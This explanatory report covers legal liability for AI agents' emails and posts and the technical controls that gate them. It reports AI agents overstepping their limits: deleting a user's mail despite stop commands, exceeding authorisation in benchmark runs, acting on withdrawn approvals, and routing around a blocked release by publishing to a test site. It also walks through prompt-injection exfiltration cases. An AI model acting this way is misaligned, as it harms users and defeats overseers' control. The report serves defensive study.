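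Whether a text triggers an action therefore depends on what reads it, and the model that writes it may not have that information. The developer knows more, such as whether the chat window loads images and which programs read the saved notes, and can change both. For the cancellation, the most useful check is at the supplier's end, where software reads the sentence and cancels the order.

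## Who answers in law for what an agent says?

If the supplier's agent cancels the wrong order, or the rental firm refuses to pay the $4,800, the dispute may end up in court. Nobody can sue the assistant, because it is not a legal person. The judge has to decide which person or company is liable, usually under rules that are older than language models.

Words have always had legal consequences under those rules. Courts hold people to offers they have accepted and award damages for careless statements or false accusations, so a firm can lose a lot of money even if its agent only writes emails.

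### Has the firm bought the goods?

American law already answers part of this question. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Section 14 deals with "electronic agents", programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A program can also form a contract with a person, which covers the case where a clerk at the supplier reads the assistant's email.

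So the firm can't avoid being bound by output (d), the acceptance of the $4,800 price, just because the owner was asleep. But section 14 says only that a contract *may* be formed this way, so an email from a program doesn't always form one. A drafters' note in the Alaska Legislature's papers stresses that the act doesn't change the ordinary rules of contract. A court would still ask whether the assistant had the authority to accept and whether anybody had made a mistake.

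The law on authority developed around employees. Suppose the owner tells a purchasing clerk never to spend more than $1,000, and the clerk accepts the $4,800 quote anyway. The clerk had no *actual authority* to accept it. The firm is still bound if its own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the clerk could agree to the price. The clerk then had *apparent authority*, and the $1,000 limit makes no difference if the supplier didn't know about it.

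The test works well for the assistant, since the firm lets it write from the company's address. The supplier has an even stronger case if the firm has paid for earlier orders that the assistant placed. If the assistant ordered $480,000 of machinery for a firm with three employees, the supplier ought to phone the firm before accepting the order. An email from the assistant claiming full authority wouldn't count for much by itself, because the supplier's belief in that authority has to come from something the firm did.

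Strictly speaking, though, apparent authority applies to people. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent. That may be worse for the firm, which can't argue that a tool exceeded its authority. If the assistant is a tool like a fax machine, the firm has presumably sent whatever comes out of it, and the firm's best defence is that there was a mistake.

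A court can cancel a contract if one side was badly wrong about its terms and the other side knew, so a claim of mistake depends on what somebody was thinking. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led buyers' software to accept offers from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what it means to know about a mistake when two programs made the deal.

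WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that four of the five judges asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had tried to profit from that. Knowledge gained at any time up to when the contract was made would count. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). *Algorithmic Contracts* describes a simpler test from the fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, who dissented. He would have let a court set the deal aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

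B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, and a person had chosen its pricing rules. Nobody at the rental firm has chosen such rules for its assistant. Suppose the supplier's clerk types $480 instead of $4,800 and the assistant accepts within seconds. The owner knew nothing about it, and the developer has never heard of the supplier. On the majority's test, the supplier might well have to sell at $480. Mance's test gives a more sensible result, because anyone in the trade would spot the missing zero.

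Unlike B2C2's program, an assistant built on a language model may have written in its reasoning that the price looked like a typing error and that it should accept before the supplier noticed. The majority's test depends on what a person knew, but here the only record of anything like knowledge is in the model's log. It would be odd to let the firm keep the bargain just because none of its staff had read that log.

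The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has tried to address this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and which covers AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The law expressly provides that an automated system may be non-deterministic (UNCITRAL, 2024). Unless the parties agree otherwise, the person who uses a system for some purpose answers for what it does. As an exception, the supplier can't rely on an acceptance that the firm could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it.

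This works much like apparent authority, but it doesn't treat the software as an employee. It protects a supplier who ships $4,800 of ordinary goods, but not one who talked the assistant into paying ten times the usual price. It is only a model, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Businesses can also settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for that purpose, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

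### What if the digger doesn't come on Friday?

Output (c), the delivery notice, can cost the customer money even if it isn't a promise. The best-known case about a chatbot's wrong information concerns a much smaller decision, buying a plane ticket.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But its answer linked to another page on the website, which explained that the airline didn't give the reduced fare after travel. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

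Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

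The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The tribunal accepted all of this in February 2024. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

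People have made a lot of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, although it was a small case. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), writing to a lawyers' mailing list, thought the tribunal had analysed the problem only superficially. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't have to work out how much care would have been enough. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had a better case.

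Still, the test is easy to apply to the delivery notice. If the assistant wrote "Friday" without checking the calendar, and the customer paid a crew to wait all day, the customer has a good claim. If the assistant did check, and the lorry broke down on Friday morning, the notice was not careless. The customer might then have a claim under the hire contract, but not for misrepresentation. The court can decide whether the notice was careless by looking at how the firm set the assistant up and whether the owner knew that the assistant had got dates wrong before.

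The link in the chatbot's answer also matters for firms, because many of them put a warning under everything an AI writes or refer the customer to their terms. *Moffatt* suggests that such a warning won't help the firm much if the answer is specific and the customer has no particular reason to doubt it.

### An accusation that nobody wrote

Output (e), the post saying that a rival's machine failed a safety inspection, may be *defamatory*, meaning a false statement to other people that could damage the rival's reputation. Several courts have considered whether an AI company is liable for such statements, with mixed results.

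In the first well-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says that Riehl found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

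In May 2025 a court in Georgia decided for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters had no losses to recover.

Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, the judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them.

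The rental firm would get little help from this ruling. Its post went to the public rather than to one sceptical journalist, the post didn't warn readers that it might be invented, and the rival may be able to name customers who left.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceiving customers. According to the complaint, none of the pages that Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes an allegation that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the summaries, even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that they were false. The company estimates its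 total losses at $110 million to $210 million.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Much of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case. Google had 30 days to request a move to federal court after receiving a letter that put the damages at $24.7 million, but it took nearly three months. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River doesn't seem to be a public figure and can point to real losses.

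In American defamation law, what a person has to prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person or business generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. The publisher doesn't need to have acted out of spite.

When a newspaper prints a falsehood, lawyers can question the reporter about what they knew. But no person chose the words of the post about the rival's machine, and a court can't call the model as a witness. The owner hadn't read the post, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the rival, so both can truthfully deny having known that the sentence was false when it appeared.

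One way round this is to tell the company about the false statements. The activist Robby Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025 to complain about false statements by its AI. His lawsuit is about 22 later statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge said an organisation's malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. If the letters reached those people, and they could have stopped the statements but did nothing, Starbuck may be able to prove malice.

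Starbuck also relied on output in which Google's AI apparently said that it was deliberately engineered to damage people like Starbuck, and that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then believe its confession. That is a good point, but at this stage the judge only had to ask whether the allegations could possibly be true, and declined to dismiss them. That decision was not a finding that a model can testify about its maker's intentions.

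Complaints made after publication also matter. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes an Illinois case in which James Keene, a former FBI operative, says AI Overviews kept calling him a convicted murderer long after he told Google this was wrong. A judge let part of the case go ahead in September 2026.

Notice doesn't help the first victim, though, and Wolf River couldn't complain about the summaries until it found out why its customers were leaving. A Munich court has granted a remedy that doesn't depend on what anybody knew. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for false claims in an AI Overview, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026). As Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, the judges treated the summary as a statement in its own right and rejected Google's argument that readers could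 check the links. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, although it usually does for damages. Google will appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

The rental firm is easier to sue than Google in one respect. Google can argue that it can't check each of the billions of answers it gives. The firm let an assistant publish under the firm's name, and a person could have read the post in ten seconds. A jury might well find the firm negligent for not checking a post that accuses a competitor of selling unsafe machines.

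The firm might try to blame the company that supplied the model. American websites often have a similar defence, because a federal law, section 230, generally protects them from liability for what other people post. But in *Starbuck*, Google argued about publication, malice and damages, and didn't argue that the words were somebody else's. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes another ruling, *Bouck*, that lets a case proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling also came at an early stage, and other courts may not follow it.

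### Is a model's output protected speech?

A company can also argue that its model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If a court accepted this for everything a model writes, governments would find it much harder to regulate agents that work by sending messages.

The question came up in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her fourteen-year-old son had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the platform. Character Technologies relied on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, rather than claiming that its chatbots had constitutional rights. On this view, banning a book harms its readers whether or not its author had a right to write it.

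In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of the claims go forward. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment, which protects human choices, also covers decisions that a company hands over to an AI.

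Judge Conway declined to rule for the company on free speech before anyone had gathered evidence, and she left room to return to the question later. Some reports wrongly described this as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech rights. Briefly's *Did Google lie about building a deadly chatbot?* reports that the ruling let Garcia begin collecting evidence. But in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court will answer the question in this case.

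The argument from users' rights is strongest for a person who asks a chatbot about politics or religion, and weaker for a supplier who receives a false acceptance. Even if all of an agent's output is speech, that does little to settle whether the rental firm is liable, because the First Amendment has never stopped courts from enforcing contracts or punishing fraud. It makes defamation harder to prove, which is why Starbuck has to show malice, but it doesn't rule out the claim.

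A related doctrine covers crimes that people commit by talking. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice sellers picketed a company to make it stop supplying their non-union competitors. Such an agreement would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the picketing, since conduct doesn't become lawful just because people carry it out partly in words. Lawyers now call such speech *speech integral to criminal conduct*, and it includes offering to sell illegal drugs and asking somebody to commit a murder.

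If the assistant emails two other rental firms to propose that all three charge at least $900 a week for a digger, the email is an attempt to fix prices, and the firm couldn't defend it as an opinion about what diggers are worth. Austin would say the law is punishing the illocutionary act. The doctrine covers only speech that contributes to some other offence, as the union's picketing did. Otherwise a legislature could make any opinion a crime and then call the opinion integral to that crime.

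States are also banning some kinds of AI output directly. Minnesota has outlawed AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop the law. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that in September a federal court refused for a second time to suspend the ban while the case continues. The court has not made a final ruling on whether the ban is constitutional.

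### Where the law looks for a mind

A California statute, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to the rental firm as well as to the company that trained the model. The statute would rule out Air Canada's argument, at least as the tribunal understood it.

But AB 316 only removes a defence. The person who sues still has to prove everything they had to prove before, including malice if the claim requires it. The firm can still argue that it took proper care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was to blame.

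The table shows how much this varies between messages. The last row is the price-fixing email, which isn't one of the original six outputs.

| What the assistant sends | What a court would mainly ask | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| (c) Delivery notice | Was the firm careless, and did the customer reasonably rely on the notice? | The customer's |
| (d) Acceptance of $4,800 | Did the firm's conduct make the assistant seem authorised? | The supplier's, unless somebody claims a mistake |
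| (e) Post about a rival | Was it false and damaging, and was the firm at fault? | Nobody's if negligence is enough, but a responsible person's if the rival is a public figure |
| Offer to fix prices | Did anyone knowingly try to make an illegal agreement? | The owner's, or that of whoever set the assistant up |

For the first two, a court can ask what the recipient was entitled to believe, without needing a theory of who is speaking. Courts can also judge carelessness, by comparing what the firm did with what a reasonable firm would have done. This may be easier when an agent sends thousands of messages, since its logs show what information it had.

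Criminal law is harder to adapt. If the owner tells the assistant to propose the price-fixing deal, the owner is guilty, just as someone who sends a child to steal is a thief. If the owner only asked it to "do something about our margins" and the assistant thought of the scheme, there may be no person with the guilty intention the offence requires. Threats raise the same problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that the state can't convict someone of making a threat unless they at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take it as one. Offences of lying to the police generally require the person to know the report is false, so they are very hard to apply to the tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia.

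Making firms strictly liable for whatever their agents say would remove the need to search for a guilty mind. For crimes this would be harsh, because it could punish an owner who had been careful and unlucky. The case is stronger for civil claims, because the firm chose to use the assistant and earns money from it, while the rival had no say. But the judge in *Walters* declined to impose strict liability (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*), and American constitutional law limits how far a state could go with statements about public figures.

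Delaware is considering a different approach, a new type of company that an AI could run by itself. State officials announced the plan in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Such a company would be a legal person, so it could owe the supplier $4,800 in its own name. The supplier could sue it, but that would be of little use if the company had no money, and the people who set it up might prefer it to have none.

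## How do present systems decide which outputs need permission?

A court can award damages for a bad email only after someone has lost money. To stop the email before it is sent, the rental firm needs an action control, and companies now sell agents with several kinds built in. Most check which tool the agent is calling. Some newer designs also track where the information in the call came from, or check that the owner's approval still holds when the email is sent.

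### Rules about tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses permission rules to control when it can use a tool. An *allow* rule lets a tool run without approval, an *ask* rule makes the software prompt the user for approval, and a *deny* rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

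The software enforces these rules, whatever the model does. A user can also write "never send email without asking" in the agent's instructions. That instruction affects what the model tries to do, but doesn't change what the software allows.

An ask rule on `send_email` would hold up the delivery notices along with the acceptance. To tell them apart, the developer could add a *hook*, code that runs before the tool and can block the call. A hook that searched each email for a price or the word "accept" would miss many acceptances. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in rules that match the text of computer commands. A rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

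### Confirmation in the browser

An agent that controls a web browser can write to people without a mail tool, and the software detects only clicks and typing. Companies that make browser agents therefore describe the actions that need permission in terms of their effects.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two separate checks. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. It is also designed to ask before a step that the user couldn't easily undo, or one that makes a "financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment". This includes payments and bookings. Permission to use a site doesn't cover these actions, and OpenAI says instructions on a website can't authorise them either.

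This suits the rental firm better than a rule about `send_email`. Accepting the supplier's price is a commitment, so ChatGPT should ask first. The post about the rival's machine doesn't commit the firm to anything, but it is hard to reverse. The delivery notice could probably go out without a prompt. All this depends on ChatGPT recognising when it is writing a commitment, which may be difficult with a phrase like "That works for us" because it doesn't look much like a payment.

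According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before each action in manual mode. In automatic mode, the default in one version of the product, Claude reviews its own actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. In every mode, it must ask before entering sensitive information into a page, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything.

Neither list mentions sending messages or publishing posts, although Anthropic advises users to watch closely or switch to manual mode when the work involves "messages sent as you". In automatic mode, Claude isn't allowed to buy a $20 phone charger, but it might email a supplier to accept a $4,800 price unless the safety review classifies that as a purchase.

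### Labels on tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The program that offers a tool can label it to help the agent's application determine when to ask the user for permission. The labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to run twice and whether it is "open-world" (deals with outside parties). If a tool has no labels, the application is supposed to assume that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to run twice and deals with outside parties.

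The labels don't work well for email. Model Context Protocol (2026) contrasts "destructive" with "additive" and tells developers to mark additive tools as non-destructive. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so developers can correctly mark `send_email` as non-destructive. An application that warned users only about destructive tools would warn the owner before the agent deleted an old draft, but not before it accepted the $4,800 price or publicly accused a rival.

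The open-world label applies to both the email and the post, but its suggested use is to have the application treat whatever the tool brings back, such as a web page with hidden instructions, as untrusted. That protects the agent from outsiders, but it doesn't give the supplier the protection it needs from the agent.

A label can also be false: a program can describe its tool as read-only and delete files anyway. For this reason, the maintainers call all the labels hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says that applications should never base decisions about tools on labels from untrusted sources. In March 2026 there were five proposals for more labels, some meant to help an application notice a dangerous combination of tools.

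| System | Email accepting a price | Public post | Plain reply to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's rules | Follows the rule for the mail tool | Follows the rule for the posting tool | No rule applies |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Should ask, as it creates a commitment | Should ask if it is hard to reverse | No confirmation |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | Safety review, which may block it or ask | Safety review, which may block it or ask | No confirmation |
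| MCP's labels | Not read-only, additive, open-world | Not read-only, additive, open-world | No label, as there is no tool |

All four leave the plain reply alone. The car dealer's assistant could offer a customer a car for $1 under any of them.

### Where did the address come from?

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that checks the data in a tool call as well as the tool. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example much like this one. The rental firm's owner types, "Find the customer's address in my last email and tell them the digger comes on Friday." CaMeL turns the request into a short program:

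```
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the customer's address in [email]",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="Delivery",
    body="The digger comes on Friday.")
```

1. A planning model writes this program. It sees the owner's request but never the email, so instructions hidden in the email can't change the plan.
2. Ordinary software runs the first line and fetches the email. It tags the contents as untrusted, because anybody can write to the firm.
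3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and has to return an email address and nothing else. The worst a hidden instruction can do here is make it return the wrong address.
4. The software tags the address as untrusted too, because it came out of the email. The sentence about Friday came from the planning model, which had seen only the owner's words, so the software trusts it.
5. Before `send_email` runs, the software applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the owner has already approved, the email goes. Otherwise the software asks the owner.

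In 2023, Willison had suggested splitting the work between two models. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that the split alone would let an attacker swap the address, which is why CaMeL adds the tags. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that the tags record who may read a piece of data as well as where it came from. If the email contained the firm's accounts, a rule could stop it from going to anyone who isn't allowed to see them.

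CaMeL is less helpful for preventing a bad purchase. Suppose the owner writes, "Accept the supplier's quote if it looks reasonable." The supplier is a trusted contact, so the acceptance passes the rule about recipients even if the price is poor. The firm could add a rule against sending text that depends on an untrusted email, but the price has to come from the supplier's email, so this rule would hold up nearly every reply to a quote. The tags record where the words came from and who may receive them, but not that the words close a deal.

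### What the security costs

CaMeL's developers said that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in what they read. Other researchers who reran the test also found CaMeL secure, but it left many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw (2026)*, which presents a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole test. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59. The adaptation may have hurt CaMeL, and researchers tend to know their own system best, but the difference is large.

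CaMeL fails at some tasks because it plans before it reads. If the owner asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the planning model has to write a program for emails it hasn't seen. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds an agent on similar principles, also finds that some kinds of task are possible only if the developer relaxes the defences, though in its design the developer must do so explicitly.

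CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One record in the database held a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the record as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's, so it obeyed the hidden instruction and emailed the data out. The fix was to make agents pass instructions and data separately.

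They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with instructions and data kept apart between agents | 0.0% |

The first figure comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack worked on GPT-5.5, even without a defence, though stronger ones might have. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results cover attempts to change an agent's plan but not the check on the recipient.

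The drop in task success seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered the success rate of those two models by less than one further point.

Writing the plan first also lets software inspect it before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a formal model and test it against rules about order, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without prior approval. If any path through the plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries again. The rental firm could use such a rule to require the owner's confirmation before any acceptance. But accepting would have to be a separate tool, because the checker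 can't detect an acceptance in the text of an email.

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that its most cautious version used 6.57 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process and companies charge for) as an undefended agent. That version still had trouble telling a fake cookie banner from a real one.

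### Approval at the moment of sending

An approval can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Suppose the owner approves the $4,800 acceptance at 9:00, then finds a cheaper supplier and withdraws the approval at 9:10. If the assistant checked for approval at 9:00 and sends the email at 9:15, it buys the goods without the owner's permission, even though it followed the last approval it saw.

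*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about approvals in Claude Code, the programming tool Cursor, and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, a user approved a command on the screen, and the agent ran it with extra arguments that the screen hadn't shown. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the approval still counted. The companies have fixed all 17 flaws.

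The proposed remedy is *commit-time authorisation*. The component that makes an effect permanent, such as a mail server or a database, checks the approval in the same step as it makes the change. It makes the change only if the approval is still in force and covers this exact action, the facts the approval relied on are still true, any earlier steps the action depends on are finished, and nobody has cancelled the task.

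A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose the owner approves a draft email that accepts $4,800. The price then changes to $5,200, and the owner approves the new draft but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live, and the second matches the current draft. A system that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval matching the draft would find both and send the email, although no live approval covers $5,200.

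Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes on their own. Five models did 18 tasks under instructions that let them change a record only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the job without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | A tool for checking |
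|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(The counts for Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's safety filters refused some of the runs.)

The first column is a partly unfair test, because without a signal the models could not have discovered some of the changes. But when the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The last column is more troubling, because the agent only had to look, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that usually did. If the owner withdraws an approval, having the software notify the agent is much safer than relying on the agent to ask.

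When the service itself checked the approval, no unauthorised change went through. The check and the scoring used the same rule, so this result was guaranteed. But the agents could often carry on after being blocked. In a test with software releases, the three strongest models were blocked from the live site in 12 runs, and in 11 of those they published to a test site for which they had separate permission.

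The rental firm could have its mail server make such a check. The check wouldn't cover an acceptance that the assistant typed into the supplier's website, because the firm doesn't run that site. It also might not reach a second agent that had already taken over part of the job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to confirm that, after an owner withdraws permission, nothing already under way can still take effect.

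### A rule that was only in the prompt

These controls all sit in software around the model, but many users rely on an instruction in the prompt instead. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, did so in February 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

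Yue's real inbox was much larger. The agent apparently had to condense the conversation to fit it into the model's memory, and the condensed version seems to have left out the rule. The agent began deleting emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This doesn't tell us much about the cause, because her question had already reminded it of the rule. An ask rule on the delete tool would have worked even if the model had forgotten everything she said. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", which seems a little hard on herself, since people normally direct agents by writing instructions.

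### How often do agents overstep?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep to what they have been told they may do. The researchers started from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and healthcare. For each task, they recorded what the user asked for, what would count as finishing and which actions the user hadn't authorised.

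One task allows the agent to read a programming forum to diagnose an error. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply there containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It did what the user wanted, but it also spoke in public on the user's behalf, which nobody had asked it to do.

The researchers left the forbidden actions possible so they could measure the agents' behavior rather than the effectiveness of technical barriers. The agent could ask a simulated user for guidance at any time. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

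Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's own agent software overstepped least often, in 10.5% of runs, and GLM 5.3 in the same software overstepped most often, in 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Models that finished more tasks were no better at keeping to their instructions.

Agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%). A defence aimed at attackers, such as CaMeL, would therefore miss much of the overstepping.

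The researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% isn't the chance that an agent will overstep on a typical errand. The figure could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one, but this is true only if all five contain the kind of temptation found in the test tasks.

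Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. Asking may have helped, or more careful agents may have asked more often. The simulated user also answered every question promptly and never approved a forbidden action, which a busy owner can't be relied on to do.

### Do people read what they approve?

*How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a software company's guide, reports Anthropic's finding that developers approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The guide adds that they do so without careful review, but the percentage can't establish that, because a developer who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were sensible. Testing whether developers pay attention would require someone to insert bad requests and count how many the developers approved.

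Still, people probably don't read the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among the system's limitations, because CaMeL also asks the user when it doesn't recognise an address. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

Companies have made their agents ask for permission less often. Claude Code's permission prompt, for example, has a "don't ask again" option that saves a rule for future requests. This works for a command that does the same thing every time. But if the owner chose it for `send_email` after approving a delivery notice, the agent could later send an email accepting an offer without asking.

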